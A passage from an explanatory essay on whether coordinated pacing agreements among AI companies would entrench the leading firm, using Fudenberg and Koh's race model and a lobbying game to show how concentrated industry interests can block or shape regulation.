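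Support from rivals weakens the charge a little. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, according to Karpf, and neither has an obvious reason to help Anthropic keep its lead. But their companies are also established, and all of them could benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

An agreement's effect on the leader's advantage depends on what it limits. A limit on the level of capability, like OpenAI's, lets a trailing company keep advancing until it reaches the limit. A limit on the rate of progress, which is part of Amodei's plan, could preserve the leader's advantage if the same rate applied to everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's yearly example, a firm that is ahead by one year of full-speed work earns about 35% more than its rival. An equal speed limit would freeze that gap. In their pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the leader slows down until its rival catches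 up, and then the two advance together. Amodei says a merit of coordinated pacing is that the companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage may make the leaders more willing to sign, but it is also what worries the critics.

Putting the government in charge would not remove the problem, because collective action problems also arise in politics, as with the coal plants. In an example from the University of Chicago slides, a factory owner and two citizens lobby a regulator, and each hour of lobbying costs $100. Regulation would be worth $175 to each citizen, or $350 in total, and blocking it would be worth $250 to the owner. The probability that the regulator sides with the citizens equals their share of the total lobbying hours. In the only equilibrium, the owner lobbies for one hour and the citizens don't lobby, so there is no regulation,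 although it would do more good than harm. If both citizens lobbied for an hour, the owner would do best to give up and each citizen would come out $75 ahead, but each would rather leave the lobbying to the other.

Like the factory owner, a few AI companies with billions of dollars at stake have an advantage over millions of people who each bear a small part of the risk. They could use it to block a limit or to shape it in their favour, for example by pushing for a licence that only large companies can afford.
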